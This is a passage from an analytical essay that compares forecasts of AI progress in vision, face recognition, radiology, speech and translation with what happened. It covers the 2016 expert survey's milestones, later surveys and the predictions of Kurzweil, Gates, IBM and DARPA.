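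Objects in odd positions remained difficult for longer. In 2014 the competition's organisers guessed that robustness to rotation would be relatively easy to achieve. But when researchers later rotated computer models of objects into unusual poses, the networks they tested lost 29.5 percent of accuracy on average. The best network, trained on about 300 million pictures, lost 14.5 percent. *Humans Beat Deep Networks at Recognizing Objects in Unusual Poses* (2024) used objects from 51 ImageNet categories, such as lawn mowers and rocking chairs, and found that people recognised them in unusual poses better than the networks did.

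In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly reported a different kind of failure. Models that combine vision and language can name almost any common object, but they may describe what is usually there instead of what is in the picture. In 2025 An Vo and collaborators altered familiar images, such as by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked leading models to count. The models answered correctly about 17 percent of the time, though they had counted correctly on the unaltered pictures. BabyVision, a test published in January 2026, covers basic skills such as following a line through a tangle. Adults averaged 94 percent, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored just under 50 percent. Stronger models have come out since both tests, so failure rates at the end of 2026 may be much lower.

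### Targets for recognising faces

Face recognition had numerical targets, which is rare in vision. In a 2002 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, the best systems failed to match 20 percent of pairs of photographs of the same person when set to accept one impostor in a thousand. NIST then ran the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a development programme that aimed to cut that failure rate to 2 percent. In NIST's next evaluation, in 2006, the best systems reached about 1 percent.

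The programme therefore beat its target on high-resolution photographs taken under controlled lighting, and better cameras account for some of the gain. When lighting was uncontrolled, as in a corridor, the best failure rate was still above 10 percent. The progress could help travellers at passport gates much more than police working from a security camera frame.

Neural networks brought a second jump in accuracy. In NIST's tests of searching for one person among 12 million, the best system's failure rate fell from 4 percent in 2014 to 0.2 percent in 2018. Here too, error rates varied widely around the average. In 2019 NIST reported that many systems were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people when both were Asian or African American than when both were white.

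Like DARPA's translation targets, these were a funded programme's goals rather than forecasts. But they show that people could meet an ambitious target on time when it specified one measure and one kind of photograph.

### Radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. His forecast was about recognising disease in scans, but his advice makes sense only if machines also take over the radiologist's job.

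If the date is 2021, the forecast about recognition was too early. That year, Karoline Freeman and collaborators reviewed studies of AI for breast cancer screening. In the large studies, 34 of 36 systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together.

AI has since become very useful for reading mammograms. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI picked out the low-risk scans, which only one radiologist then read, and marked suspicious areas on the others. Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. Results published in January 2026 show that it also missed no more cancers than standard screening, judging by those that appeared before the next appointment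 (1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without). But radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial doesn't show that AI alone is better than they are.

General-purpose models did much worse on a wider range of cases. In a 2025 test with 50 deliberately difficult scans, radiologists diagnosed 83 percent correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5 30 percent. Models have improved a lot since then, so this result doesn't settle whether the ten-year version of Hinton's forecast, which ended in 2026, came true. Taken strictly, the forecast requires a system that beats radiologists across the scans they normally read, and neither mammography results nor a test of 50 difficult scans can show that.

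Hinton's advice about training was wrong. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists that year than in 2016. Training a radiologist takes about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed his advice, the supply of new radiologists would have stopped from about 2021, while demand was growing.

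Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, and most approved AI products look for only one or a few conditions. Faster reading can also increase the demand for scans. Someone could therefore be roughly right about how well networks would recognise tumours and still be wrong about the profession. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most scans together. The Swedish trial supports this forecast, which is more modest than the one implied by his advice that hospitals stop training radiologists.

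### A lenient and a strict date for object recognition

By a lenient standard, machines matched people at recognising objects in 2015. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* dates beginner-level performance to 2012 and superhuman performance to 2015. The comparison relies on one tired volunteer, but ResNet beat him by more than chance would explain. The date moves to 2020 if the comparison instead uses Shankar and colleagues' five trained people and corrected labels.

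2021 or 2022 is a reasonable date for everyday objects photographed from ordinary but varied angles, because CLIP and CoCa lost little accuracy on ObjectNet. This date is less certain than the ImageNet dates because it is based on that small loss rather than a direct comparison with people.

A strict reading requires a machine to identify common objects in any position, in drawings as well as photographs, as reliably as a person does. By December 2026 nobody had shown that. In 2024 people were still better than machines at recognizing objects in unusual poses, but that comparison came before the latest models, which may already do as well as people.

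The comic's five-year estimate, which looked much too cautious within a month, ran until 2019. As a forecast for recognizing objects in general, it was four years later than the lenient date of 2015, but two or three years earlier than the evidence from ObjectNet suggests.

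## How did the 2016 survey's speech, translation and image milestones fare?

The 2016 survey covered speech, translation and images together, and asked for probabilities instead of single dates. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues emailed 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 percent) replied. The replies came in May and June 2016, a few months before Google switched to neural translation and Microsoft declared parity on Switchboard. Those who replied had slightly fewer citations and slightly less experience than those who didn't.

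Each respondent saw four of the survey's 32 milestones, picked at random, so each milestone drew between 24 and 52 answers. Respondents forecast when each task would become feasible, meaning within a year's work for a top lab. Eight of the milestones concern speech, translation or images. The table keeps close to the survey's wording and counts the published medians from mid-2016:

| Milestone | Answers | Median (years) | Date |
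|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly group images of unseen objects into classes, after training on labelled images of completely different classes | 29 | 7.4 | Late 2023 |
| Transcribe speech in a variety of accents and a noisy environment as well as a typical human | 33 | 7.8 | Early 2024 |
| Translate about as well as a fluent bilingual unskilled at translation, for most types of text and most popular languages | 42 | 8 | Mid-2024 |
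| Read a passage aloud so that an expert listener can't distinguish the recording from a voice actor's | 43 | 9 | Mid-2025 |
| See one labelled image of a new object, then recognise it in real scenes as well as a typical human | 32 | 9.4 | Late 2025 |
| Translate speech in a new language, given only unlimited films with subtitles | 38 | 10 | Mid-2026 |
| Watch a short video of a scene, then make a realistic video of it from a substantially different angle | 42 | 11.6 | Start of 2028 |
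| Translate a newly discovered language into English as well as a team of experts, using one document in both languages | 35 | 16.6 | Start of 2033 |

The standards vary widely. A typical human listener is much easier to match than a voice actor or a team of experts. The milestones about grouping images, subtitled films and new camera angles include no comparison with human performance, which leaves more room for argument about whether anyone has reached them.

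### Two ways of asking for a date

The organisers randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of each question. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years version, they estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both versions measure the same belief, so the answers should agree.

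The two versions of the transcription question produced different forecasts. The fixed-probabilities version asked how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 50 percent chance of being reached, and the median answer was 10. The fixed-years version asked how likely the milestone was to be reached within 10 years, and the median answer was 65 percent. Only 17 people answered one version and 16 the other, so some of this difference may be luck.

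The fixed-years version usually produced later forecasts, as AI Impacts points out. For recognising an object after one image, the fixed-probabilities median reached 50 percent at 8 years, while the fixed-years median was 25 percent at 10 years. Among the eight milestones, the fixed-years answers were later for four, about the same for three and earlier only for transcription. *When do ML Researchers Think Specific Tasks will be Automated?* (Grace, 2017) reports that the median respondent gave either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being automated within ten years, depending on how the question was worded.

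To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using a standard family of curves called gamma distributions. They then averaged the curves of all n respondents:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability respondent i gives to the task being feasible within t years. The published median is the time at which the average, F(t), reaches 50 percent, which can differ from the date the middle respondent would give. Suppose two of five respondents are certain that a task will be feasible within five years, and the other three give it a 20 percent chance. The average is 52 percent, so the published median is under five years, even though three of the five respondents think that unlikely.

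Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. The 26 people who answered the fixed-probabilities version of the translation question put a 50% chance of reaching the milestone anywhere from 2 to 40 years away.

### Levermore's score

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged all 32 milestones in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Because a lab needs up to a year to build something feasible, Levermore treated any milestone publicly achieved by then as having been feasible 5.5 years after the survey. Levermore counted ten such milestones, compared with about nine expected, and gave a 90 percent chance that the true number was between 7 and 15.

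Estimating the expected number required some guesswork, because respondents had given years for only three probabilities. To calculate the Brier score, Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest of these, with a minimum of 10 percent. For transcription, the medians were a 10 percent chance within 5 years and a 50 percent chance within 10, so the forecast at 5.5 years counted as 10 percent, rather than the 14 percent given by a straight line between the two points. Rounding made little difference there, but it cut the translation forecast from about 35 to 10 percent.

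Levermore first calculated a Brier score of 0.19, then revised it to 0.21 after changing the verdicts on two computer game milestones. Even shifting every date by a factor of 1.2, instead of 1.5, worsened the revised score, to 0.25 for later dates and 0.24 for earlier ones. Randomly swapping the forecasts between milestones gave 0.31, which suggests the respondents had some idea of which tasks would be easiest.

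The rounding makes the comparison with shifted dates less convincing, though, because a small change in the dates can produce a large change in the score. Several milestones had a 50 percent chance at exactly 5 years, so they counted as 50 percent likely at the 5.5-year mark. Multiplying 5 years by 1.2 gives 6, which is past that mark, so the same forecasts then count as 10 percent.

Levermore judged three of the eight speech, translation and image milestones to have happened: transcription, grouping unseen images and making a video from a new angle. Linear interpolation between the survey's points implies that respondents expected about 1.9 of the eight to have happened. Applying Levermore's method to these eight alone gives a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. The respondents' good overall score is therefore weak evidence of how well they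 forecast progress in speech, translation and vision.

Levermore judged that machines had matched typical people at transcription but not untrained bilinguals at translation, and acknowledged that the verdicts were somewhat subjective. A reader scoring the same survey had reached the opposite conclusion about both. Reversing both verdicts would not change the Brier score, since rounding gave each milestone a 10 percent chance. Levermore's table lists the milestone about new camera angles as "Generate video from a photograph", which is a different task from the one in the survey.

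The forecasts look worse under a stricter count. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) estimated that the 2016 respondents had expected 3.9 of the tracked milestones to happen by the start of 2022. They counted only two, in poker and Atari games, though chance could explain a shortfall of that size. A year later, Levermore agreed about poker but marked the Atari milestone as unmet, so the two analyses disagree even about games with numerical scores.

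### Speech and translation in December 2026

By December 2026, the median dates for six of the eight milestones had passed. Researchers had given some of the tasks far more attention than others, so the quality of the evidence varies.

On a lenient reading, machines matched untrained bilinguals in 2018, when Microsoft's system outscored non-professional translators. That was six years earlier than forecast.

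On a strict reading, machines must translate as well as an untrained bilingual for most types of text and most popular languages. The 2025 WMT results meet that standard. Translating from English, systems outscored professional translators in Czech and Chinese and came close in Egyptian Arabic and Japanese, and an untrained bilingual would presumably do worse than a professional. Machines did poorly in Maasai and Icelandic, but these aren't among the most popular languages, and mistakes in translating speech don't count against a milestone about text. On this reading, machines reached the milestone in about 2025, a year after the median forecast.

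On a lenient reading, the transcription milestone was met in late 2023, when OpenAI released the version of Whisper that later matched or beat native listeners on noisy English sentences. That was within months of the forecast. Microsoft's 2016 result on Switchboard doesn't meet even the lenient reading, because the milestone requires varied accents and noise. It is still unclear whether machines have met the strict reading, because researchers have tested accents and noise separately against human listeners, but not together in a room where several people are talking. Since the milestone requires only the performance of a typical person, machines are probably closer to meeting it than to meeting the ASRU statement about transcribers.

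Computers improved quickly at reading aloud after the survey. In December 2017, Google researchers reported that listeners rated their Tacotron 2 system 4.53 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.58 for recordings of a professional speaker. Listeners slightly preferred the person when they heard the two side by side. Xu Tan and collaborators at Microsoft closed that gap in 2022 with their NaturalSpeech system. Listeners compared it with a human reader on a scale from −3 to +3, and the average difference was 0.01, which was not statistically significant.

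Under a lenient interpretation, NaturalSpeech arguably met the milestone three years ahead of the forecast. But its listeners heard only single sentences, and the human reader was an audiobook volunteer rather than a voice actor. In a 2025 experiment by Nadine Lavan and collaborators, people judged 58 percent of cloned voices and 62 percent of real voices to be human, which is close to parity for short clips. A voice actor reading a novel also has to give each character a distinct voice and decide when to slow down. Expert listeners do not appear to have judged a machine's performance of a long passage in any published test, so it is unclear whether the milestone has been met under a strict interpretation.

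#### Learning a language from very little

The milestone about subtitled films is the hardest to judge. It doesn't specify how good the translation has to be, and the survey's phrase "subtitles in the new language" is unclear. Subtitles in the language of the film show which words the actors are saying but not what they mean, so a system would have to work out the meaning from the pictures or its knowledge of other languages. Subtitles in a language it already knows would make the task much easier.

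OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings from the internet, paired with text, mostly captions or transcripts written by people. About 125,000 of those hours paired speech in other languages with English text. Whisper could translate many languages into English, so on a lenient reading the milestone may have been met in 2022, four years earlier than forecast.

Whisper translated Welsh unusually badly, even though OpenAI had collected what it thought were 9,000 hours of translated Welsh. Most of the recordings were actually English speech with English captions, which a language detector had mislabelled as Welsh.

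A strict test would withhold everything in the new language except subtitled films. No laboratory seems to have published one, perhaps because nobody has a practical reason to train a system that way when other data is available. It is therefore unknown whether the milestone has been met under the strict reading, and the lack of a test is little evidence about whether a well-resourced lab could meet it.

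Kalamang is a better substitute for a newly discovered language. It has fewer than 200 speakers, in western New Guinea, and almost no presence on the internet, so language models can't have learned much of it in training. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and collaborators gave models a Kalamang grammar book, a list of about 2,000 words and about 400 translated sentences. They scored the models' translations by how many short runs of characters each shared with a correct translation. The models' best scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

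Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, announced in February 2024, could process the whole book at once. Its translations into Kalamang scored about 5.5 out of 6 in a human evaluation, almost the same as the human learner's 5.6. Its translations from Kalamang into English scored 4.1, compared with the learner's 5.5.

The milestone required translation into English, the direction in which Gemini fell short. Gemini was also compared with one human learner, whereas the milestone specified a team of experts. And Gemini had a grammar book that explains the language, while the milestone allowed only a single document in both languages. That last difference may matter less than it seems, because Seth Aycock and collaborators found in 2024 that nearly all the benefit of the Kalamang book came from its translated examples rather than its explanations of grammar.

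The milestone is therefore still open on both readings, but the forecast date of 2033 has not arrived. Much stronger models have come out since Gemini 1.5 Pro, and one of them may already match the learner. If so, the forecast was several years too late on a lenient reading.

### Images in December 2026

Researchers usually test learning from one image by showing a system one example from each of five categories and asking it to sort new pictures among them. At the time of the survey, the best systems scored about 45 percent on a standard version of this test, where guessing would score 20 percent. Shell Xu Hu and collaborators reached 95 percent in 2022. Judged leniently, the milestone was therefore met three years earlier than forecast.

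But choosing between five categories is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar animal in a nature photograph, when it could be any of thousands of things. The 2022 system had also been trained on unlabelled pictures that included the test categories, so the objects were not new to it. Today's largest models raise the same problem, because their training data includes pictures of almost everything. A model that recognises a platypus after one example may already have been trained on thousands of platypus pictures. A strict test would need objects that are new to the model, photographed in ordinary scenes and shown to people as well. Without such a test, it remains unclear whether the milestone has been met on the strict reading.

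One test closely matches the survey's wording for the milestone on grouping unseen images. A system learns from 882 labelled ImageNet categories, then groups pictures from 30 other categories without being told what any of them show. In 2017 the best method put about 74 percent of pictures in the right group. Enrico Fini and collaborators raised this to about 91 percent in 2021, two years before the forecast date.

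The survey doesn't define "correctly", so someone could reasonably require more than 91 percent. The test also gives the system the number of groups, and none of the pictures come from categories it has already learned. When researchers mixed 500 new ImageNet categories with 500 familiar ones in 2023, a leading method correctly grouped fewer than half of the pictures from the new categories. On a strict reading, the milestone is at least three years late.

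The forecast for making a video from a new angle was the one most clearly too late. In March 2020, Ben Mildenhall and collaborators introduced neural radiance fields (NeRF). They trained a small neural network on photographs of one scene, taken from known positions. For any point in space and any viewing direction, the network outputs a colour and a density. To draw the scene from a new position, the program follows a ray from the camera through each pixel and adds up the colours along it, giving more weight to denser points. The results were realistic enough to make a convincing moving shot, eight years before the forecast date.

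The survey gave a harder example, a walk through a house based on a video that took a very different path. Most tests of NeRF had compared its pictures with photographs taken close to the original ones. In 2023, Frederik Warburg and collaborators recorded each scene along two separate paths and found that NeRF's pictures of views along the second path often contained floating blobs and distorted surfaces. Since then, researchers have used image generators to clean up such errors and fill in missing parts. A generator can make the video look realistic, but it may invent parts of the house that the original video didn't show. On a strict reading, the video must also be faithful to the house, which remains unproven with a year left before the forecast's deadline.

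### Results on a lenient and a strict reading

The table gives the median forecast for each milestone and the outcome. The figures in brackets are signed errors in years:

| Milestone | Forecast | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group unseen images | 2023 | 2021 (+2) | Open, at least 3 years late |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2024 | 2023 (+1) | Open, at least 2 years late |
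| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 2024 | 2018 (+6) | 2025 (−1) |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2025 | 2022 (+3) | Open, at least 1 year late |
| Recognise an object after one image | 2025 | 2022 (+3) | Open, at least 1 year late |
| Translate speech learned from subtitled films | 2026 | 2022 (+4) | Open, some months late |
| Make a video from a new angle | 2028 | 2020 (+8) | Open, not yet due |
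| Translate a newly discovered language | 2033 | Open, not yet due | Open, not yet due |

On a lenient reading, seven of the eight milestones arrived early, by an average of almost four years. The forecast errors may be up to a year larger, because a task becomes feasible before anyone demonstrates it. On a strict reading, only one of the six milestones due by the end of 2026 has arrived, and it was late.

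Both counts are biased. The lenient count uses the first success that anyone reported on any suitable test, so it selects the most favourable of many attempts. The strict count may miss milestones that have been reached, because for several of them nobody has run the test that would settle the matter. Subtitled films are counted as "open" as much from a lack of interest as from a lack of ability, although respondents were asked to ignore whether a lab would choose to do the work.

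### How later surveys dated the same milestones

Zhang and colleagues surveyed another group of machine learning researchers in 2019 and used answers from 296 of them for their forecasts. They asked about 18 of the 2016 milestones, including five of the eight. They asked when each would be "achieved and made public" rather than when it would be feasible. This is easier to check, but it can't happen before the milestone is feasible. A later forecast may therefore reflect only the new question, while an earlier one reflects a real change of opinion.

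The median forecast moved earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones. For the five about speech, translation and images, the typical answers to the two versions of the question were:

| Milestone | Years to an even chance, 2016 | Years to an even chance, 2019 | Chance within 10 years, 2016 | Chance within 10 years, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 7 | 5 | 50% | 80% |
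| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 10 | 5 | 65% | 80% |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 10 | 3 | 50% | 95% |
| Recognise an object after one image | 8 | 10 | 25% | 60% |
| Group unseen images | 4.5 | 5 | 50% | 98% |

The surveys were more than three years apart, so the predicted wait for a milestone could get shorter while the predicted date got later. The year by which respondents gave translation an even chance moved from 2023 to 2024. For reading aloud, it moved from 2026 to 2022, the year NaturalSpeech matched a human reader. Tacotron 2 came out between the surveys, and respondents probably knew how good it sounded.

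In answers to one version of the question, the forecast date for grouping unseen images moved about four years later, but in answers to the other, researchers went from giving it an even chance by 2026 to being almost certain of it by 2029. Only 11 to 25 people answered each version in 2019, and the statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether opinion had changed overall.

Nine of the 2016 respondents gave years for translation in both the 2016 and 2019 surveys. Their median estimate of the time until an even chance of reaching the milestone was 5 years in 2016 (by 2021) and 10 years in 2019 (by 2029). Between the surveys, Microsoft had claimed human parity, and other researchers had shown flaws in the claim. Nine people are too few to show a trend, and the stricter question may explain part of the change, but the optimism in the 2019 results came from a different set of people.

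#### Forecasting what had already happened

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues later ran the largest surveys, questioning 738 researchers in summer 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, and reported them in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They returned to the original definition of feasibility and kept all 32 of the 2016 milestones, whether or not they thought labs had already reached them.

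Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 milestones and later for 11. On average, they moved one year earlier. But of the 18 milestones compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the new forecasts. This seems to contradict the 2019 survey, in which most dates had moved earlier. The surveys had different respondents and combined their answers differently, so they don't show that the same people became more optimistic and then less so.

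Respondents also gave future dates for all eight speech, translation and image milestones, although on a lenient reading labs had reached six of them before October 2023. Poker is a clearer example. Zhang and colleagues had dropped it from their survey because a program called Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, but the 2022 and 2023 respondents still estimated when machines would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker.

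Some respondents may have read the milestones strictly, as speech researchers did when they forecast human-level transcription for 2030. Others may not have known about the results. Each person received four tasks at random, so a robotics specialist might have had to assess progress in translation.

The survey's method made the problem worse. It asked how many years it would take until a task was feasible, which implies that it isn't feasible yet. The researchers also fitted gamma curves to the answers. These curves cover only positive numbers of years, so the combined forecast always gives a future date, even if many respondents think the task is already feasible. In 2023, the researchers counted answers of "never" as 100 million years, which pushes the average curve even later.

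When labs may already have reached a milestone, the 2022 and 2023 dates are therefore better evidence of how researchers interpreted its wording than of how well they predict progress.

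## Did inventors, companies and trend lines forecast better than surveys?

The surveys combined the guesses of many researchers. Over the same period, inventors and companies announced their own dates, often while selling the technology or seeking money to develop it. A few researchers extended trend lines from past results. Many of these forecasts concern the same milestones as the surveys, which allows a direct comparison of accuracy.

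### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil founded a speech recognition company in 1982, so he knew the technology well and had an interest in promoting it. He bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that the price and performance of information technology improve exponentially and predictably. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he expected translating telephones in the first decade of the 2000s.

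His next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), was more detailed, and Moore quotes its speech forecasts. It predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking, commonly use translating telephones for many pairs of languages, and do most routine business with an animated face. By 2019, they would mostly use computers through gestures and spoken conversation, and deaf people would read what others were saying on displays in their lenses.

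The forecasts about everyday use did badly. People still type most text, so the forecast for dictation was at least 17 years too early, and so was the one about animated faces. Swiping a phone screen could arguably count as a gesture, but people still don't use speech for most of their interactions with computers. The forecast about lenses did better as a forecast of what the technology could do. In 2025, six years after Kurzweil's date, Meta began selling glasses that can display live captions.

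Kurzweil's own verdict was much kinder. In early 2010, he counted 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as correct or "essentially correct", according to John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he divided the same book into 147 predictions and counted 127. Stuart Armstrong, who also studied famous AI predictions, recruited volunteers to judge them independently. Their results appear in *Assessing Kurzweil* and, for the 2019 predictions, in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020):

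| Judges | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly | False or mostly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Volunteers from the website Youtopia | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

The rest were partly true or impossible to decide. For 2019, about half of the volunteers' judgements were a flat "false", by far the most common verdict.

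#### Why the counts differ so much

Part of the gap comes from how late a prediction can be and still count as correct. Kurzweil says he predicted decades, not exact years, so he marked a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true soon afterwards. He adds that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries, so an error of a few years supports his view over theirs. That is a fair reply to someone who said "never", but Kurzweil also writes that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and by that standard a few years matter. Rennie points out that anyone who had started a business in 1999 that relied on speech translation being widespread within ten years could have been in trouble.

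The judges also read the wording differently. Kurzweil defended his prediction that translating telephones would be commonly used by citing Jibbigo, an iPhone app launched in October 2009 that translated speech between Spanish and English. He argued that "commonly used" does not mean ubiquitous, and that the app later topped the Japanese charts within days of its launch there. But he had predicted common use for *many* language pairs, and Jibbigo did not add Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi Arabic until 2010. According to *Kurzweil Part 2* (2011), a critical blog post, he admitted that people did not create most text by speech, yet marked that prediction "partially correct" because two speech apps had come out at the end of 2009. In both cases he defended a forecast about how widely people would use a technology with evidence that the technology worked.

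Finally, the percentages depend on how the judge divides up the text. Suppose someone predicts that most cars will drive themselves and adds three consequences. If the cars don't arrive, a judge could count one error or four. Splitting can also help the forecaster. One volunteer noted that Kurzweil was wrong to predict "intelligent roads" for long journeys but got a separate point for saying that local roads would still be mostly conventional.

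The overall percentages are therefore weak evidence about the speech and translation forecasts. The five 2019 predictions that all 34 volunteers judged false were about things like three-dimensional images in phone calls and simulated touch. A commenter on Armstrong's first assessment argued in 2020 that Kurzweil's errors were mostly about hardware, and that his forecasts of speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had recently come true. The commenter also doubted that anyone could have predicted this in 1999 by extending the progress of the methods then in use. This seems right about what the systems can do, but it doesn't make the forecasts of how most people would use them correct.

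### Dates from Microsoft and IBM

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, predicted the spread of speech recognition for more than a decade. In *The Road Ahead* (1995), quoted in Elon University's database of predictions, he expected computers to be able to decipher an arbitrary sentence within ten years. In 1997 he said that within ten years Microsoft would have "perfected" speech recognition and output well enough to make them a standard part of the interface, according to *Bill Gates' predictions about speech recognition* (2006). In March 2004 he told a conference that speech would be in every device within ten years. InternetNews' *2014* reports that he expected people to dictate to their PCs and talk to their phones.

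The 2004 forecast was the best of these. By 2014, the main smartphone brands had speech recognition, as did Windows and Apple computers. "Every device" was an exaggeration, but a lenient judge could call the forecast correct. The 1997 forecast was half right. Windows Vista made dictation a standard feature in 2007, exactly on time, but nobody had perfected it. The software had turned "Dear Mom" into "Dear Aunt, let's set so double the killer delete select all" at a demonstration for financial analysts six months earlier.

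Gates did worse when he predicted what people would choose. In February 2008 he said that Microsoft expected people to make more internet searches by speech than by typing within five years, which they still don't. Market analyst Ri Pierce-Grove disagreed. In Speech Technology's *Bill Opens the Gates for Speech*, she said that the keyboard and mouse had too many advantages for people to abandon them, and that speech would matter more for searching on phones. She had considered which tool would suit which situation, and her forecast was right.

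Gates's success with the 2004 forecast is weak evidence of skill because he made so many forecasts that one would probably be right. Tilkov (2005), in *See BillG follow the DRY Principle*, repeats the blogger Matthew Thomas's mocking summary of the dates Gates had given for mainstream speech recognition, which run from 2001 to 2015 in no particular order. Gates was more cautious in an interview quoted in Microsoft's *Bill Gates on Speech Recognition*, where he said it was hard to pick a date when speech would beat the keyboard.

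IBM made a more specific forecast in January 2007, when it listed real-time speech translation among five innovations that would change people's lives by 2012. NTT Docomo launched its translated phone calls in November 2012, so IBM was right about the technology, though it had changed few people's lives by then.

Xuedong Huang of Microsoft wrongly forecast human-level voice translation by 2020, but he did better with speech recognition. In January 2016 he said it would reach parity with people within three years, but added that "understanding is a different story". Microsoft declared parity on Switchboard nine months later. Huang had the advantage of knowing how his company's research was going, and the best systems were already close to the human score. Microsoft also chose the test and announced the result, so he was partly forecasting what his own company would do.

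### The EARS targets

In 2002, DARPA began a speech recognition programme called EARS (Effective Affordable Reusable Speech-to-Text). Its central goal was to cut the error rate on telephone conversations to a fifth within five years. Nelson Morgan, who directed a research institute in Berkeley, called this "extremely ambitious" in Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*.

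The targets below and the 2003 results come from *EARS STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004). The 2004 result comes from *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English conversational telephone speech recognition system* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005). DARPA used the same test recordings each year, so a fall in the error rate could not come from easier material.

| Year | Telephone target | Telephone result | Broadcast target | Broadcast result |
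|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (start) | – | 27.8% | – | 18.0% |
| 2003 | 22.2% | 17.4% | 14.4% | 12.3% |
| 2004 | 15.6% | 13.5% | 9.6% | – |
| 2005 | 10.0% | – | 6.0% | – |
| 2007 | 5.6% | – | – | – |

The researchers beat both telephone targets that came due and halved the error rate in two years. But DARPA cancelled the programme halfway through, in March 2005, so nobody found out whether the researchers could have met the remaining targets.

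They would probably have struggled to meet the final target. The 2004 system made 22.8 percent fewer errors than the same team's 2003 system. Three more years at that pace would have brought the error rate to about 6.2 percent in 2007, slightly above the target. The final target also required a system to work as fast as people speak, while the 2004 system took about 18 times as long. Woodland called the later targets "extremely challenging" even when the programme was ahead of schedule.

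Microsoft and IBM roughly matched the final target on Switchboard in 2016 and 2017. If the Switchboard calls were about as hard as DARPA's, the 2007 target was nine or ten years too early. But the programme helped make the later results possible by paying for about 2,000 hours of recorded telephone conversations, which both companies used to train the systems they compared with human transcribers.

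### How many hours of speech would it take?

While DARPA was paying for more recordings, Moore tried to estimate how many hours of speech human-level recognition would require. The first version of the calculation is in *There's No Data Like More Data* (2001), and the second is in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2003). The calculation does not forecast a date.

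Moore used experiments in which Lori Lamel and collaborators had trained a recogniser of broadcast news on increasing amounts of speech. With 8 hours its error rate was 26.4 percent, with 28 hours it was 24.3 percent and with 140 hours it was 21.0 percent. When Moore plotted these results against the logarithm of the hours, they fell close to a straight line:

E(h) = a − b × log₁₀(h)

Here E is the error rate after h hours of training, and b is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase in hours removes, about 4.3 in this experiment. Going from 10 to 100 hours therefore lowers the error rate as much as going from 100,000 to a million. Eliminating the remaining 21 points would take almost five more tenfold increases, to about 10 million hours.

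A version of the experiment with better-checked training transcripts lowered this to about 3 million hours, and later experiments by the same group gave 600,000 to 800,000. Moore estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an 80-year-old about 150,000. A machine would therefore need between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of listening. With only a ten-year-old's 10,000 hours, it would get 10 to 20 percent of words wrong.

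Moore concluded that collecting more data would not be a satisfactory way to reach human performance, and that researchers needed a method that would change the slope of the line.

The calculation was sensitive to the target error rate and, far more, to the choice of results to extend. It aimed for an error rate near zero, but individual listeners have a rate of about 2 percent on business news, and allowing that would cut the 10 million hours by almost two-thirds. In one of the later experiments, the error rate fell steeply over the first hour of training data and then more slowly. A line through the three largest training sets reaches zero at about 750,000 hours, in keeping with Moore's estimate, but a line through all five reaches it at about 2,700. Moore's higher estimate was more sensible, because Zweig's *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* describes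 a system trained on 2,100 hours, and systems of that generation were nowhere near zero.

#### What happened when the hours arrived

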